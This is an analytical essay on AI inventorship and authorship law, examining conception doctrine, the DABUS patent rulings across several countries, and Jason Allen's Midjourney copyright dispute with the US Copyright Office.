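Patent law is the better place to test the view, because its conception doctrine describes the mental act in detail. But judges can't observe that act, so in the AZT case the Federal Circuit required evidence to corroborate the inventors' own word, preferably a description from the time that would have let an expert make the invention. Burroughs Wellcome's draft patent application from February 1985 served this purpose.

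Suppose an AI system had done the five employees' work. The company asks for an AIDS treatment, and the system reads the mouse test results, selects AZT and writes the same draft on the same day. This is plausible, since PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) describes AI agents as active participants in drug discovery that generate patentable output.

The draft would still name a particular drug for a particular disease. It would be just as complete, since Barr and Novopharm conceded that a skilled person could learn what to do from it, and that doesn't depend on who wrote it. The company's computer records could show the date, probably more reliably than a human witness.

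Permanence might be harder to show. A system that proposed AZT on Monday and another compound on Tuesday, or listed a thousand candidates without choosing among them, would have no settled idea. But one that kept to AZT while the tests went ahead would meet the requirement, as the employees did. For the sixth patent, the records would have to show that the system predicted a rise in T-cells before the patient study reported one. It would not be enough that an expert could work out the rise from what the system had written, just as it was not enough for the employees.

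So the system could supply every kind of evidence the court relied on. If it still hasn't conceived anything, it must lack something the draft and the records don't show.

That missing thing can't be confidence that the drug will work, or good reasons for choosing it, since the AZT ruling made both irrelevant. A recent dispute over CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, was a harder test of whether confidence matters. Under the older rules that applied, a patent went to whoever invented first. Two groups claimed to have been first to make a version that works in the cells of animals and other complex organisms. The University of California led one group, and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, led the other. In 2022 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's tribunal, ruled for Broad. It relied heavily on emails in which the California scientists doubted their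 results. In one, Jennifer Doudna called the latest experiments "disappointing" and wondered whether part of the design was to blame.

In *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025), the Federal Circuit overturned the board's finding on conception. The judges held that the scientists did not need to know their system would work, and that their doubts mattered only if those doubts had changed the idea itself. The board also had to consider whether the experiments needed more than routine methods, and whether other laboratories had succeeded with such methods. The scientists' emails were about as direct a record of their thinking as a court could hope for, yet the judges told the board to look at what happened to the design.

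Sherkow (2025), in *A “Bare Hope of A Result”*, calls the court's decision self-contradictory and in tension with the law of conception. The decision also did not change the outcome. In *Judgment 37 C.F.R. § 41.127(a)* (2026), the Patent Trial and Appeal Board again found that the California group had not shown an early enough conception. According to Knobbe Martens' *One Battle After Another*, the board ruled this way because the scientists kept making substantive changes to their system.

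In *The Decision on Priority*, Noonan (2026) objects that the board again gave too much weight to the California scientists' difficulties. The board had reasoned that a complete idea would not have taken seven months of diligent work to carry out. But Broad's scientists had also recorded frustrations, which seemed to disappear once they learned of a key component of the California design. If Noonan is right, the same outward signs can support opposite conclusions about who had the idea.

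A defender of the view can accept all this. Confidence is an attitude towards an idea, and the law can disregard the attitude while still requiring the idea. Evidence that someone had an idea is also different from the idea, and can exist without it. The AZT judges made the same distinction when they wrote that the draft application was not a conception, because "conception occurs in the inventors' minds, not on paper". Judge Lourie, who dissented in part, drew the distinction more strictly. He called corroboration "evidentiary proof that the mental act of invention occurred on a certain date", and he objected to treating the success or failure of later experiments as a sign of whether the act was complete.

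This reply is stronger for AI than for people. A detailed draft is good evidence that a human had an idea, because humans rarely write one without having the idea first. An AI system that learned to write from human documents might produce a convincing draft without first having the idea. The imagined AZT system's draft would therefore be weaker evidence of a mind than the employees' draft was, even if the two were identical.

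But the reply shows only that a machine could pass the outward test without having a mind, not that machines have no minds. No court has examined that question. When the claimants are human, judges assume they have minds and use the evidence to find out which of them had which idea and when. The requirement then separates the person who thought of the T-cell effect from the person who merely wrote down facts that imply it. Courts have so far not used it to separate a human from a machine. The Federal Circuit rejected DABUS because an "individual" is a human being, without considering whether a machine can conceive of anything.

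It is also unclear what counts as a "mind". If a mind must be conscious, a court would need a way to detect consciousness in a machine, and the doctrine does not provide one. If a mind only has to hold a specific idea and be able to apply it, an AI system might well qualify. Courts have not had to choose between these readings because every human inventor fits both. The AZT judges said their rules ensure nobody gets a patent before the idea is developed enough to point to a definite invention. A detailed draft meets that concern whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

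Conceiving an invention is different from pursuing a goal. Broder and his colleague at the NIH skillfully pursued a treatment for AIDS, and they plainly had both minds and agency, but they did not conceive the use of AZT. Burroughs Wellcome had the same goal before it chose a drug, and at that stage it had conceived nothing either. Conversely, a chemist could write down a complete design for a drug and then lose interest in it. As Judge Lourie pointed out, a conception that nobody carries out is still a conception. A court that found a mind in an AI system and credited it with an invention would have established that the system had a particular idea by a particular date. It would not have to ask whether the system was trying to achieve anything, or what it would do if someone obstructed it.

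## The view that credit goes to the human who directs the machine

Most people who make things with AI want to be named as the inventor or author themselves, rather than have the machine named. On this view, the courts were right to reject DABUS as an inventor because an AI system is a tool, and credit depends on what a person did with it. People likewise consider the photographer, not the camera, to be the author of a photograph, even though the photographer draws none of it.

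Under this approach, a court does not have to decide whether a machine has a mind. It can look at what the person did, which usually leaves some record. But it must decide how much direction is enough, and the answers so far differ widely. The US Copyright Office refused to register a work by an artist who had entered at least 624 prompts (written instructions to an AI system). Swiss judges ruled that Thaler counts as the inventor of the fractal container, even though he had spent years telling patent offices that DABUS invented it.

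### The photographer's choices

American lawyers on both sides rely on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about whether a photograph can have an author. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a company that sold copies argued that a photograph has no author because it only records what is in front of the lens. The Court accepted that this might be true of some photographs, but held that Sarony was the author of this one because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

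Sarony won because he controlled what ended up in the picture. Later judges have used the same test to limit what photographers own. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a photographer had taken a picture of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. A federal appeals court held that his copyright did not cover the pose, their clothes, or the church against a blue sky, because he had not created those things.

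American courts have also ruled on whether people who direct other people are authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in the case of the 624 prompts, collects several examples. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do, but wrote none of the code, was not an author. A home builder who gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author either. But a man who assembled a series of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them could be an author, because the printer's part was "rote or mechanical transcription".

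Patent law, unlike copyright law, credits the person who had the idea. The AZT team were inventors because the idea was theirs, although other people did the testing. Someone who directs a machine therefore has to show that they determined the expression if they want a copyright, and that the idea was in some sense theirs if they want a patent.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen of Colorado made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" in 2022 with Midjourney, a system that turns text into pictures. The picture won a state art competition. When he applied to register the copyright that September, he named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Copyright Office found out from press coverage and began asking questions. It refused to register the work, reconsidered twice at his request, and refused both times, so he sued in September 2024.

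The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Thaler does not decide Allen's case, because Thaler had named no human author. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, an article by the law firm Munck Wilson, says the ruling left open how much human contribution copyright requires, and that Allen's case will address this question.

Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, or about 2,500 in all. He also used a feature that produces four new images resembling a chosen one in style and composition. Once he had an image he found acceptable, he fixed details in Photoshop and used software to increase the resolution.

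In January 2025 the Office published the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Allen challenged this position in a motion that August. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he began with the Supreme Court's rule that even a slight amount of creativity is enough for copyright. He compared himself to Sarony, saying that he had a specific picture in mind and made choices about genre, tone, colour, realism and era until the result matched it. He also argued that artists have always benefited from accidents and that the Office should not police their methods.

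Photography gives this argument considerable support. A street photographer who keeps one frame out of two thousand gets a copyright in it without having arranged anyone in the scene. The Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that it had always accepted that the picture was creative but doubted that the creativity was Allen's.

Its main test was control, and its best evidence was that a single prompt can produce several different pictures. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers, all with different forms, shades and eyes. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four bunnies. Several had high ears, one had an ear missing, and at least one looked unhappy. Longer prompts did not solve the problem. A user who asked for an elderly woman as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship got a woman who did not look elderly, in a generic science-fiction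 setting, with a viewscreen the user had not described. Midjourney warned users that the system would randomize anything they left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

None of these prompts was Allen's. He had described his prompts in general terms but refused to disclose the wording, saying that doing so would be like explaining a magic trick. The Office could not compare his prompts with the image, so it argued that no written description could settle every detail of such a complex picture. He had not claimed, for example, to have specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the lights.

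The Office did not require an author to foresee the result. Allen relied on a 1951 ruling where the judges remarked that a clap of thunder might jolt an engraver's hand, and that the engraver could adopt the resulting slip and copyright it. The Office answered that artists can own their own accidents. The slip came from the engraver's hand, but the surprises in Allen's picture came from Midjourney. Unpredictability therefore does not disqualify an artist by itself, but it is evidence about where a detail came from.

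Predictability would not be enough either. Suppose a system always returned the same owl for the same prompt. A user who had seen the owl before could foresee its yellow eyes, and might type the prompt to get them. By the alignment researchers' definition she would intend them, but the Office would presumably say that she had not drawn them or decided how they should look. The Office said that whether authors must intend what they make was not at issue in Allen's case.

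The number of prompts did not help Allen either. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work does not earn a copyright. The Office treated the 624 attempts as a sign that he lacked control, since someone with control shouldn't need so many. It added that nothing in the record showed that his first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. It argued that at each stage he could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again.

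This seems overstated. The Office's own account includes a variations feature that carried the style and composition of a chosen image into the next four, so at least some of Allen's choices could shape later images. The Office also acknowledged that newer models, released in early 2025, let users edit an image step by step in plain English, but said that the case did not concern them. Someone who tells such a model to darken one dress and leave everything else alone has a kind of control that Allen did not have. A ruling in the Office's favour might have little bearing on people who use current systems.

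The Office gave even less weight to choosing a favourite image. A collector who commissions a painting and turns down several attempts has not painted the one she accepts. Allen conceded that choosing one shell on a beach may not make the shell yours. But arranging things can count as authorship. The Office registered the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, along with the creator's selection of the images and arrangement of them with the text, but refused to protect the images themselves, which the creator had made using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts.

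Allen's edits to the Midjourney image were his least controversial contribution. The examiner thought they added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the rest. Allen found this requirement "troubling" and refused. The Office says it has registered thousands of works created using AI. It probably would have granted Allen a registration too, so the dispute is about how much of the image is his work.

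The court may not settle that question even when it rules. The Office argues that the judge should overturn its refusal only if it was arbitrary or contrary to law, and that even then he could only order the Office to reconsider. The Artificial Inventor Project's list of filings ends with Allen's reply of 27 February 2026 and includes no decision.

### Prompts in Beijing and Prague

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court had already credited someone who worked much as Allen did. In *Li v. Liu*, Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, and Liu, a blogger, had used the portrait without permission to illustrate an article. Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the system's parameters, and adjusted both after seeing the first results. The judges found that these choices reflected Li's aesthetic judgement and held that Li was the author.

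Li and Allen both described a picture in words, looked at what came back, and tried again. The Beijing judges counted this as shaping the picture, while the Copyright Office counts it as supplying ideas. Both accepted that the software drew the picture, but they disagreed about how many of its details an author has to settle personally. Li also showed the court the prompts and settings, while Allen kept his wording secret.

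Other claimants have also lost for lack of evidence. In a dispute reported in 2025, the Beijing Internet Court refused protection to a claimant who could not produce records of how an image was made and offered a later re-creation instead. In 2023, the Municipal Court in Prague rejected a claim by a man who said he had instructed the image generator DALL-E to make a picture of hands signing a contract, which a law firm had copied from his website. The judges held that the AI system could not be the author and that the claimant had not proved that he was, because he offered only his own word. They also doubted that a prompt was more than an idea. Someone who did make detailed choices could still lose if they did not keep records of them.

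### DABUS in Germany and Switzerland

In patent law, two courts have considered what Thaler would need to have done to be the container's inventor himself. He applied for a German patent on it in October 2019, naming DABUS as the inventor. After the patent office refused, he proposed several alternatives. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on all of them in *DABUS* on 11 June 2024.

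| What Thaler proposed | Outcome | The court's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name DABUS as the inventor, care of Thaler | Refused | Only a natural person can be an inventor |
| Name nobody | Refused | The law requires a name, and it is possible to identify a human contributor even when AI was used |
| Name Thaler, and add to the description that DABUS created the invention | Refused | The addition makes it unclear whether Thaler is really the inventor |
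| Name Thaler, "which prompted" DABUS to generate the invention | Accepted | The wording presents DABUS as a means that Thaler used |

The last two proposals describe the same events, with Thaler as the inventor and DABUS generating the invention. The judges refused the third partly on the procedural ground that Thaler could not change the description at that stage, but they objected mainly to its wording. If DABUS "created" the invention, a reader can't tell whether it was an aid or a rival to the named inventor, whereas a person who prompts a machine is clearly in charge.

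"Prompted" is a slightly misleading translation because it suggests that Thaler typed an instruction. The German court (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024) used the verb *veranlassen*, which means to cause or induce something, so switching DABUS on might be enough.

The legal test is whether a human contribution "significantly influenced the overall success". The contribution does not have to be inventive in its own right. German courts exclude only contributions that made no real difference to the solution and those made on another person's instructions. For AI, the judges mentioned making, owning or possessing the system, programming or training it in a special way, starting the search, and checking and selecting the results, but did not decide which of these would be enough.

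The judges were confident that some human would always qualify, even if the AI system made the main contribution. They reasoned that, according to current science, no system searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence". This is the closest the ruling comes to a finding about machines, and it is hard to imagine a counterexample, since somebody builds every system and turns it on. The claim holds whether a person does nearly all of the work or almost none.

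Nobody checked whether Thaler had influenced the result. The court said the patent office cannot verify the named inventor during the application. People who think they are the true inventor can bring a separate claim to have the application transferred to them. German law therefore has not settled how much human input is required, although a single clause about it is enough on the application form.

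The Swiss judges looked more closely at what Thaler had done. His application covered both the container and the beacon, and reached the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) in 2024. After a public hearing that October, the judges asked him for more evidence, and he submitted a statement about how DABUS had produced the invention. He maintained that it had worked without anyone giving it a problem to solve. The Swiss patent office called this technically impossible but never explained what a human must have contributed. In the court's *Urteil vom 26. Juni 2025* (2025), the judges doubted Thaler's account but found that they did not need to decide whether it was true.

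For those who hold this view, the undisputed facts were enough to credit Thaler. He had been involved in supplying data to DABUS and training it, and he had passed the finished invention to his patent attorneys.

To reach this result, the judges reviewed legal scholars' proposals for who should count as the inventor. The candidates included the person who combines the data sets and designs a special way of collecting the data, and the user who gives the system a problem. Most of the scholars preferred the person who sees the output and recognizes it as a patentable invention. The judges found this understandable because a patent depends on the result, not on how it was reached, and people can patent even accidental discoveries. They wrote that investing in the means of inventing does not make anyone an inventor, although the German court had left open whether owning the system might be enough.

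There was little evidence that Thaler had recognized the invention. He wrote in his statement that DABUS had converted its chains of ideas into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". The judges inferred that he had received the finished solution and realized it could be protected. But people can forward a text without seeing what is new in it, and Thaler had told the British patent office that the machine itself identified the invention as novel.

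The judges did not say how much any one of these contributions would count, only that a person who makes several of them is likely to qualify as at least a co-inventor. The Federal Administrative Court's press release *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025) gives a firmer rule. A person qualifies by contributing substantially to the AI system's data processing, recognizing the outcome as a patentable invention, and applying for the patent.

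The German and Swiss cases involved the same machine and the same container, and the judges in both let Thaler proceed as the inventor. The German judges accepted his description of his role without checking it. The Swiss judges examined his conduct and credited him on that basis, although he had asked to be named because he owned DABUS. Being named was only his third choice, and the Swiss judges counted it as one-sixth of a win when they divided the legal costs.

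Stephen Thaler would have had a harder time under the American standard, because supplying general training data to his machine, DABUS, would not show that he had conceived the food container. The American patent office's notice does not settle whether reading the machine's description of the container would be enough to show conception. Most of the scholars whose views the Swiss judges surveyed would accept him as the inventor if he read the description and recognized that the container was patentable.

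*Inventorship and IP after Knowledge-Creating AI*, the abstract of a philosophy talk from PhilTech Talks, criticizes the Swiss decision as an example of courts formally requiring a human creator while the human's contribution becomes increasingly nominal. The criticism applies at least as well to the German ruling, under which the human's contribution could be no more than a claim on a form.

### What is left over for the machine

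In copyright cases, the machine's share is whatever the human did not contribute. The Copyright Office reasoned this way about Allen's picture when it wrote that "every element not described had to be generated by Midjourney". That share includes the random noise from which Midjourney starts each image, patterns the model learned from its training data, and the company's decisions about how the system should work. If Midjourney had anything like a purpose of its own, that would be included too. The Office does not try to separate these things, and asks for a brief disclaimer without precise proportions.

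A court can also decline to credit a person for a result when no machine is involved. In 2011 another federal appeals court held that a wildflower garden in a Chicago park could not be copyrighted, because it owed its form to the forces of nature. Someone had planned and planted the garden, but the judges did not attribute the result to that person, nor did they conclude that nature was an agent.

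In the patent cases, once Thaler has done enough to be the inventor, he gets credit for the whole container, including whatever DABUS worked out by itself. If the Swiss judges had followed the Copyright Office's approach, they might have credited him with supplying the data and treated the container's shape as having no inventor. Whether a human gets credit for a machine's work can therefore depend on whether patent or copyright law applies, even when the machine does exactly the same work.

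The recognition test also assumes that the machine is not itself an inventor. Someone who notices that a spilled chemical has formed a useful coating can be its inventor, but someone who notices that a colleague's finished design is patentable can't be, because the colleague already is. To credit the person who recognizes an AI system's output, a court has to treat the system like the spill. The Swiss judges had already held that only a natural person can be an inventor, so they could do this without showing that DABUS worked more like an accident than like a colleague.

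Defenders of the view can reply that courts have no reason to examine the machine, because a court's job is to allocate rights among people. To decide that a home builder did not draw his own floor plan, a judge has to know what the builder contributed, but doesn't have to assess the draughtsman's talents. If a machine can't own anything, investigating how it produced its share of the work would be expensive and change nobody's rights. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and could hardly investigate the inner workings of every system that applicants use.

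This reply seems right about what courts need. But it also means that their findings about the human's share are poor evidence about the machine. Subtracting the human's share from the work doesn't show whether the system pursues a goal or produces noise, and when a claimant has lost the records, what is left includes choices that a person made.

The Copyright Office examined Midjourney's behaviour to check how closely its pictures followed the prompts, but a system can follow prompts badly without having any agency. If a program ignores the prompt and colours each part of a canvas at random, the user controls nothing and the whole picture goes into the remainder. A second system might work out what the user wants, compare each draft with the instructions, and correct it until every requested detail is right. This system behaves much more like something pursuing a goal, but the remainder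 is much smaller because the user controls far more of the picture.

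## The view that a machine can itself invent

On 30 July 2021 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia ruled that an AI system can be an inventor. *AI-generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia* (Hamer, John and Moloney, 2022) reports that this made Australia the first country whose courts had accepted the idea. An appeal court reversed him nine months later, but his judgment sets out a view many people find natural, that an inventor is whatever does the inventing. In the same way, a machine that washes dishes is called a dishwasher whether or not it has a mind or can own property.

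### Abbott's case for equal treatment

One way to apply this view is to ask whether the law would call a person the inventor if they had done exactly what the machine did. Thaler argued along these lines in a statement to the British patent office, which the High Court quotes. He accepted that a human can sometimes be the inventor of a machine's output, for instance by skilfully writing a program to solve a particular problem, choosing special data for it, or recognising that an output is inventive. He denied that anyone had done these things for the container or the beacon, so a person in DABUS's place would have qualified as the inventor.

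Ryan Abbott, the law professor who leads the Artificial Inventor Project, has argued that the law should treat the behaviour of people and machines alike when they do the same job. His reasons are mostly practical. In a 2016 article that Justice Beach quoted, Abbott imagined someone, C, who gives an AI system some public schematics and tells it to design an iPhone battery that lasts twice as long. The system returns a finished design, perhaps already laid out as a patent application. C has contributed very little. If the law credits whoever recognizes the invention, as most of the scholars in the Swiss case preferred, the inventor might be an intern who read the report first, or a visitor to C's house. This problem wouldn't arise if C designed the battery unaided, because C would be the inventor whether or not anyone recognized the invention.

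In the copyright case, Abbott and Lamoureux argued that Thaler's picture would certainly have qualified for protection if he had made it without a computer. They also argued that rewarding authors is only a means of getting more works to the public, and that protecting machine-made works does this too, by encouraging people to build and use the machines.

None of this requires a machine to have a mind, although Thaler thinks his does. After the D.C. Circuit ruled against him, he told Rosen (2025), in *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations, as “Automatoners” Prevail Again*, that DABUS has mental states that fluctuate as a human's do. He also answered the court's points about lifespans and signatures, saying that his collection of retired computers showed that machines wear out and that DABUS had a "neural fingerprint" better than a signature. These claims are much harder to defend than Abbott's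 argument, which does not depend on them.

### Justice Beach's reasoning

Australian regulations require anyone who brings an international patent application into the country to name the inventor. Thaler named DABUS, and the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that the application had lapsed because a machine cannot be an inventor. Thaler challenged that decision in the Federal Court of Australia in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021).

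Justice Beach began with the word "inventor", which has its ordinary meaning because the Patents Act 1990 doesn't define it. He pointed out that it is an agent noun, a noun made from a verb to name whatever performs the action. Such nouns can cover things as well as people, as "lawnmower" and "dishwasher" do. He also cited "computer", as Thaler's side later did in Canada. The Commissioner relied on dictionaries that define an inventor as someone who invents. Beach replied that dictionaries record past usage, and that nobody needed a definition covering things that invent until such things were possible.

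He also considered the purpose of the Act, which is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation and the spread of technology. He reasoned that patents on machine-made inventions would encourage people to develop inventive machines and use what they produce, while owners who could not get patents might keep the inventions secret. The Commissioner's reading would leave some new, useful and non-obvious products with no inventor and therefore no patent, which Beach considered the opposite of the Act's purpose.

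He also saw no need for a mental act. Under Australian law, whether something involves an inventive step depends on whether it would have been obvious to a hypothetical skilled person, not on the real inventor's thoughts. He wrote that someone who defines thought as what happens in a human brain has "conveniently defined away the problem at hand". American judges, by contrast, treat conception in the inventor's mind as the core of inventing.

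Beach's account of DABUS largely followed Thaler's. People first taught the system basic concepts, for example by grouping "money" with "currency", "bill" and "capital". Later it offered combinations of concepts for a human to approve or reject, and finally it ran freely. Beach accepted "for present purposes" that it could generate new patterns and adapt to new situations without further human input. But he was willing to call it only semi-autonomous, a label he noted was less ambitious than Thaler's.

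To explain what autonomy might involve, he asked who sets the system's goal, whether the system can choose between ways of reaching it, and who selects its data. For each question, he assumed the answer that favoured the machine. On those assumptions, he thought, nobody could seriously call the system "just a brute force computational tool".

The Commissioner relied mainly on section 15 of the Act, which allows a patent to go only to the inventor, to someone entitled to have the patent assigned to them, to someone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor", or to the legal representative of any of these people who has died. The Commissioner argued that a machine cannot own or assign anything. Beach agreed, but he called it a fallacy to conclude from this that a machine cannot invent, because section 15 is about who may be granted a patent. Beach thought Thaler could derive title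 from DABUS, even though DABUS had never held it, because Thaler owned and controlled the machine and its output came into his possession, much as the owner of an animal owns its young. The British judges later rejected a similar argument.

### The appeals

In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (Allsop, Nicholas and colleagues, 2022), five judges of the same court heard the Commissioner's appeal and unanimously restored the Deputy Commissioner's decision. They read section 15 as a chain that starts with the inventor. Somebody has to make the first assignment, and a thing without a legal identity can't do so. On their reading, title that comes "from the inventor" must come from a natural person, so every route to a patent begins with one.

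The judges found support in the history of patent law, which had long treated a patent as a reward for the inventor's ingenuity. They acknowledged that none of the earlier cases had involved AI. They also quoted a 2015 ruling by the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, that an invention must be "something brought about by human action". That case was about a human gene, and the problem was that nature had produced the genetic information in it. A machine's product is not obviously in the same position, because people built and ran the machine. The judges wrote that such cases assumed a need for "human agency", by which they seem to have meant only that a person brought the invention about.

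The judges criticized Beach for deciding what policy would be desirable and then treating it as the purpose of the Act. They also rejected his premise that an invention like the container would be unpatentable unless DABUS could be its inventor. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but who counts as an inventor is a question of law, so whether the container had a human inventor "remains undecided". If anyone had argued the point, the judges might have had to consider that Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the code, and paid the running costs.

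Thaler asked the High Court of Australia to hear a further appeal, and three of its judges refused on 11 November 2022. Mark Summerfield's blog post *DABUS Down* (Patentology, 2022) reproduces parts of the hearing. The judges wanted to know whether Thaler himself might be the inventor, but the agreed facts prevented either side from arguing that he was. Justice Edelman complained that without submissions on this "we are groping in the dark", and Justice Gordon concluded that the case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions of principle. The five judges' ruling stands, but without the High Court's endorsement. Hamer and colleagues, whose firm had represented Thaler, called AI-generated inventions unpatentable "for now".

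### The South African patent

South Africa had granted Thaler a patent in July 2021, shortly before Beach's judgment, with DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. The South African office registers patents without examining whether the invention is new or non-obvious. The Artificial Inventor Project points out that the office does check formalities, including the inventor's name.

The grant has some significance, since other offices refused Thaler's forms at the same stage. But an official who checks a form may only be checking that the inventor field is filled in. Even if the office did decide that a machine may be named there, that was a decision about legal status, and the grant is not evidence of how DABUS produced the container. Rosen also lists Saudi Arabia as having recognized DABUS but doesn't describe the decision.

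### The pressure to name a human

Thaler warned the Japanese judges that applicants would name humans who had invented nothing, a concern his side had raised earlier in Australia. At the Australian High Court hearing, Justice Edelman suggested that Thaler could have named himself and waited for the Commissioner to object that the AI system was the real inventor. Thaler's barrister, David Shavin, replied that this would encourage an applicant to state something "he does not believe to be true". Thaler told Rosen that machines will generate an explosion of new concepts, "many of which humans will claim as their own".

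The incentive he describes exists. Patent offices almost everywhere refuse an applicant who names a machine, but they are unlikely to question one who names a human. Thaler's own applications in Germany and Switzerland, where judges let him be named as the inventor, are an example. The forms don't show whether his account of DABUS is accurate. If it is, the law has pushed him into a false statement. If it isn't, the later forms, which name him, are correct.

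Other cases are equally ambiguous. George and Walsh's *Can AI invent?* describes a patent granted in 2005 on industrial controllers that John Koza and colleagues discovered using genetic programming, a method in which a computer repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the best. The patent names only the humans. MIT's patent application for halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with a neural network, also names only humans, five in total. The five may well have done enough to deserve the credit, but the application would probably look the same if they hadn't.

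### The evidence about DABUS

The Australian courts worked from six agreed facts. Two were about AI in general and DABUS's use of neural networks. The other four were that DABUS's output was the alleged invention, that DABUS was not a person, that Thaler owned and maintained the system, and that he was not the inventor. None explained how DABUS had arrived at the container. Allsop and colleagues noted that most of Beach's technical background was not in evidence, and neither was a long passage in which Thaler called DABUS "a paradigm shift in machine learning". Thaler responded that the background was uncontroversial and that the decision had not depended on it. The law firm Ashurst notes that the British courts had also only assumed that his account was true.

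George, a legal scholar, and Walsh, a computer scientist, compared the claim of autonomy with a paper that Thaler published in 2021. They identified three things that a human had done:

- Thaler supplied a fairly small number of basic concepts, including "container", "surface" and "fractal", which DABUS then joined together. Engineers were already using fractal shapes in antennas and heat exchangers, which may be why he included that one.
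- A human "mentor" encouraged promising ideas and cut off others. Thaler wrote that the container formed "largely through generative learning involving reward signalling by a mentor".
- Someone had to interpret the output, which for the container began "food drink in fractal bottle increase surface area making faster heat transfer". Thaler wrote that the mentor learned to understand such phrases through experience with the system.

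George and Walsh conclude that DABUS was probably a tool, or at a stretch a joint inventor with Thaler.

The first objection seems the weakest, because human inventors also get their concepts from other people, and nobody credits the AZT team's chemistry teachers with inventing the drug. The strength of the third depends on how much the interpreter added. The phrase that George and Walsh quote mentions heat transfer but not interlocking containers, one of the main advantages claimed in the patent application. DABUS may have produced more than this phrase, but if it didn't, a person contributed an important part of the idea.

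The mentoring is the most serious problem for Thaler. There are far too many combinations of concepts to explore them all, so whoever rewards some and discards others steers the search. That seems to contradict what he told the British office. His defenders could say that the mentor helped only during training and that the container emerged later, when DABUS was running freely. But Thaler wrote in his 2021 paper that the container formed largely under the mentor's rewards. George and Walsh relied on Thaler's writings and did not test DABUS, so they have mainly shown that his descriptions are hard to reconcile.

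Within six weeks, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition criticized Beach's judgment in *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?* (Kim, Drexl and colleagues, 2021). They observed that agent nouns also describe tools. A lawnmower cuts grass, but that doesn't settle whether the machine or the gardener deserves credit for the lawn. They also accused him of assuming that AI was autonomous without citing one verified invention that lacked a human inventor. He had taken his examples of AI in drug research from a report for the European Commission, which also said that "fully autonomous creation or invention by AI does not exist". In their view, he had mistaken automation, where a device carries out a process without human help, for autonomy, which implies that the device determines its own course.

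The report also predicted that autonomous invention would not exist for the foreseeable future, which looks wrong today. AI agents now plan long pieces of research and explain the results in ordinary language, so they don't need a person to guide every step or interpret what they find. This strengthens the case that some machine can invent, but it isn't evidence that DABUS did so in 2018.

### Whether a system could fail the test

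Beach ruled that an AI system can be an inventor, but he did not rule that DABUS was one. He said the rules required only a name at that stage, and it was not yet necessary to consider whether the named entity had invented anything. Taken literally, this would allow an application to pass that stage even if it named an object that could not invent anything.

The rest of his reasoning doesn't provide much of a test either. Calling "inventor" an agent noun leaves open what counts as inventing. A product can fail the requirement of an inventive step, but that requirement applies to the product, not to whatever made it, so a program that strings words together at random might pass if it happened to describe an excellent container.

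In a small experiment, George and Walsh gave a language model part of Thaler's patent application and asked it to continue with a second invention. They ran it 25 times and chose the most promising result, a rubber glove with a fractal gripping surface. They found no American patent application since 1976 with both "glove" and "fractal" in its abstract or claims, so the idea may have been new. The model proposed the glove and people selected it, but Beach didn't specify in his judgment whether proposing or selecting an idea counts as inventing it.

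Beach's questions about autonomy are more useful, because a system can do badly on them. In 2003 researchers used genetic programming to design an antenna shaped like an unwound paper clip, and it flew on a NASA spacecraft in 2006. The program had great freedom over the shape, but it did not decide that an antenna was needed. Beach quoted a hypothetical from the legal scholar Erica Fraser in which a machine in deep space loses contact with Earth, then designs a new antenna and prints it on board. That machine would do better on these questions, because it would have to respond to a problem nobody anticipated.

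Beach treated autonomy as a matter of degree but did not say how much an inventor needs. He also assumed the answers to his questions instead of applying them to the evidence about DABUS. By his own description, the "hot buttons" that determined which ideas the system reinforced were set in advance, and if George and Walsh are right, Thaler also supplied the concepts. DABUS would then rate low on autonomy over both its goals and its data. Beach's list of questions is still the closest any DABUS ruling comes to what alignment researchers ask about agency.

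### Whether doing the same job matters

The Commissioner also argued that patents exist to encourage people to invent, and that an AI system is not a person, so there is nobody to encourage. This argument would apply even if DABUS did everything Thaler claimed. A factory might pay its workers a bonus for each finished part without owing one to a robot that makes identical parts. If the law names inventors because people respond to rewards, that is a reason to treat humans and machines differently even when they do the same work.

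Beach and Abbott would answer that the reward goes to the people who build and use the machine. This is a reasonable argument for allowing patents on machine-made inventions, but it depends on how those people will behave, not on whether the machine resembles a human inventor. The law could encourage them just as well by giving the patent to the machine's owner and leaving the inventor's name blank, as Thaler proposed in Europe. Abbott and Thaler also argue that an honest register should record what actually did the work. Unless someone has checked that the machine did the work, this is not a good reason to name it.

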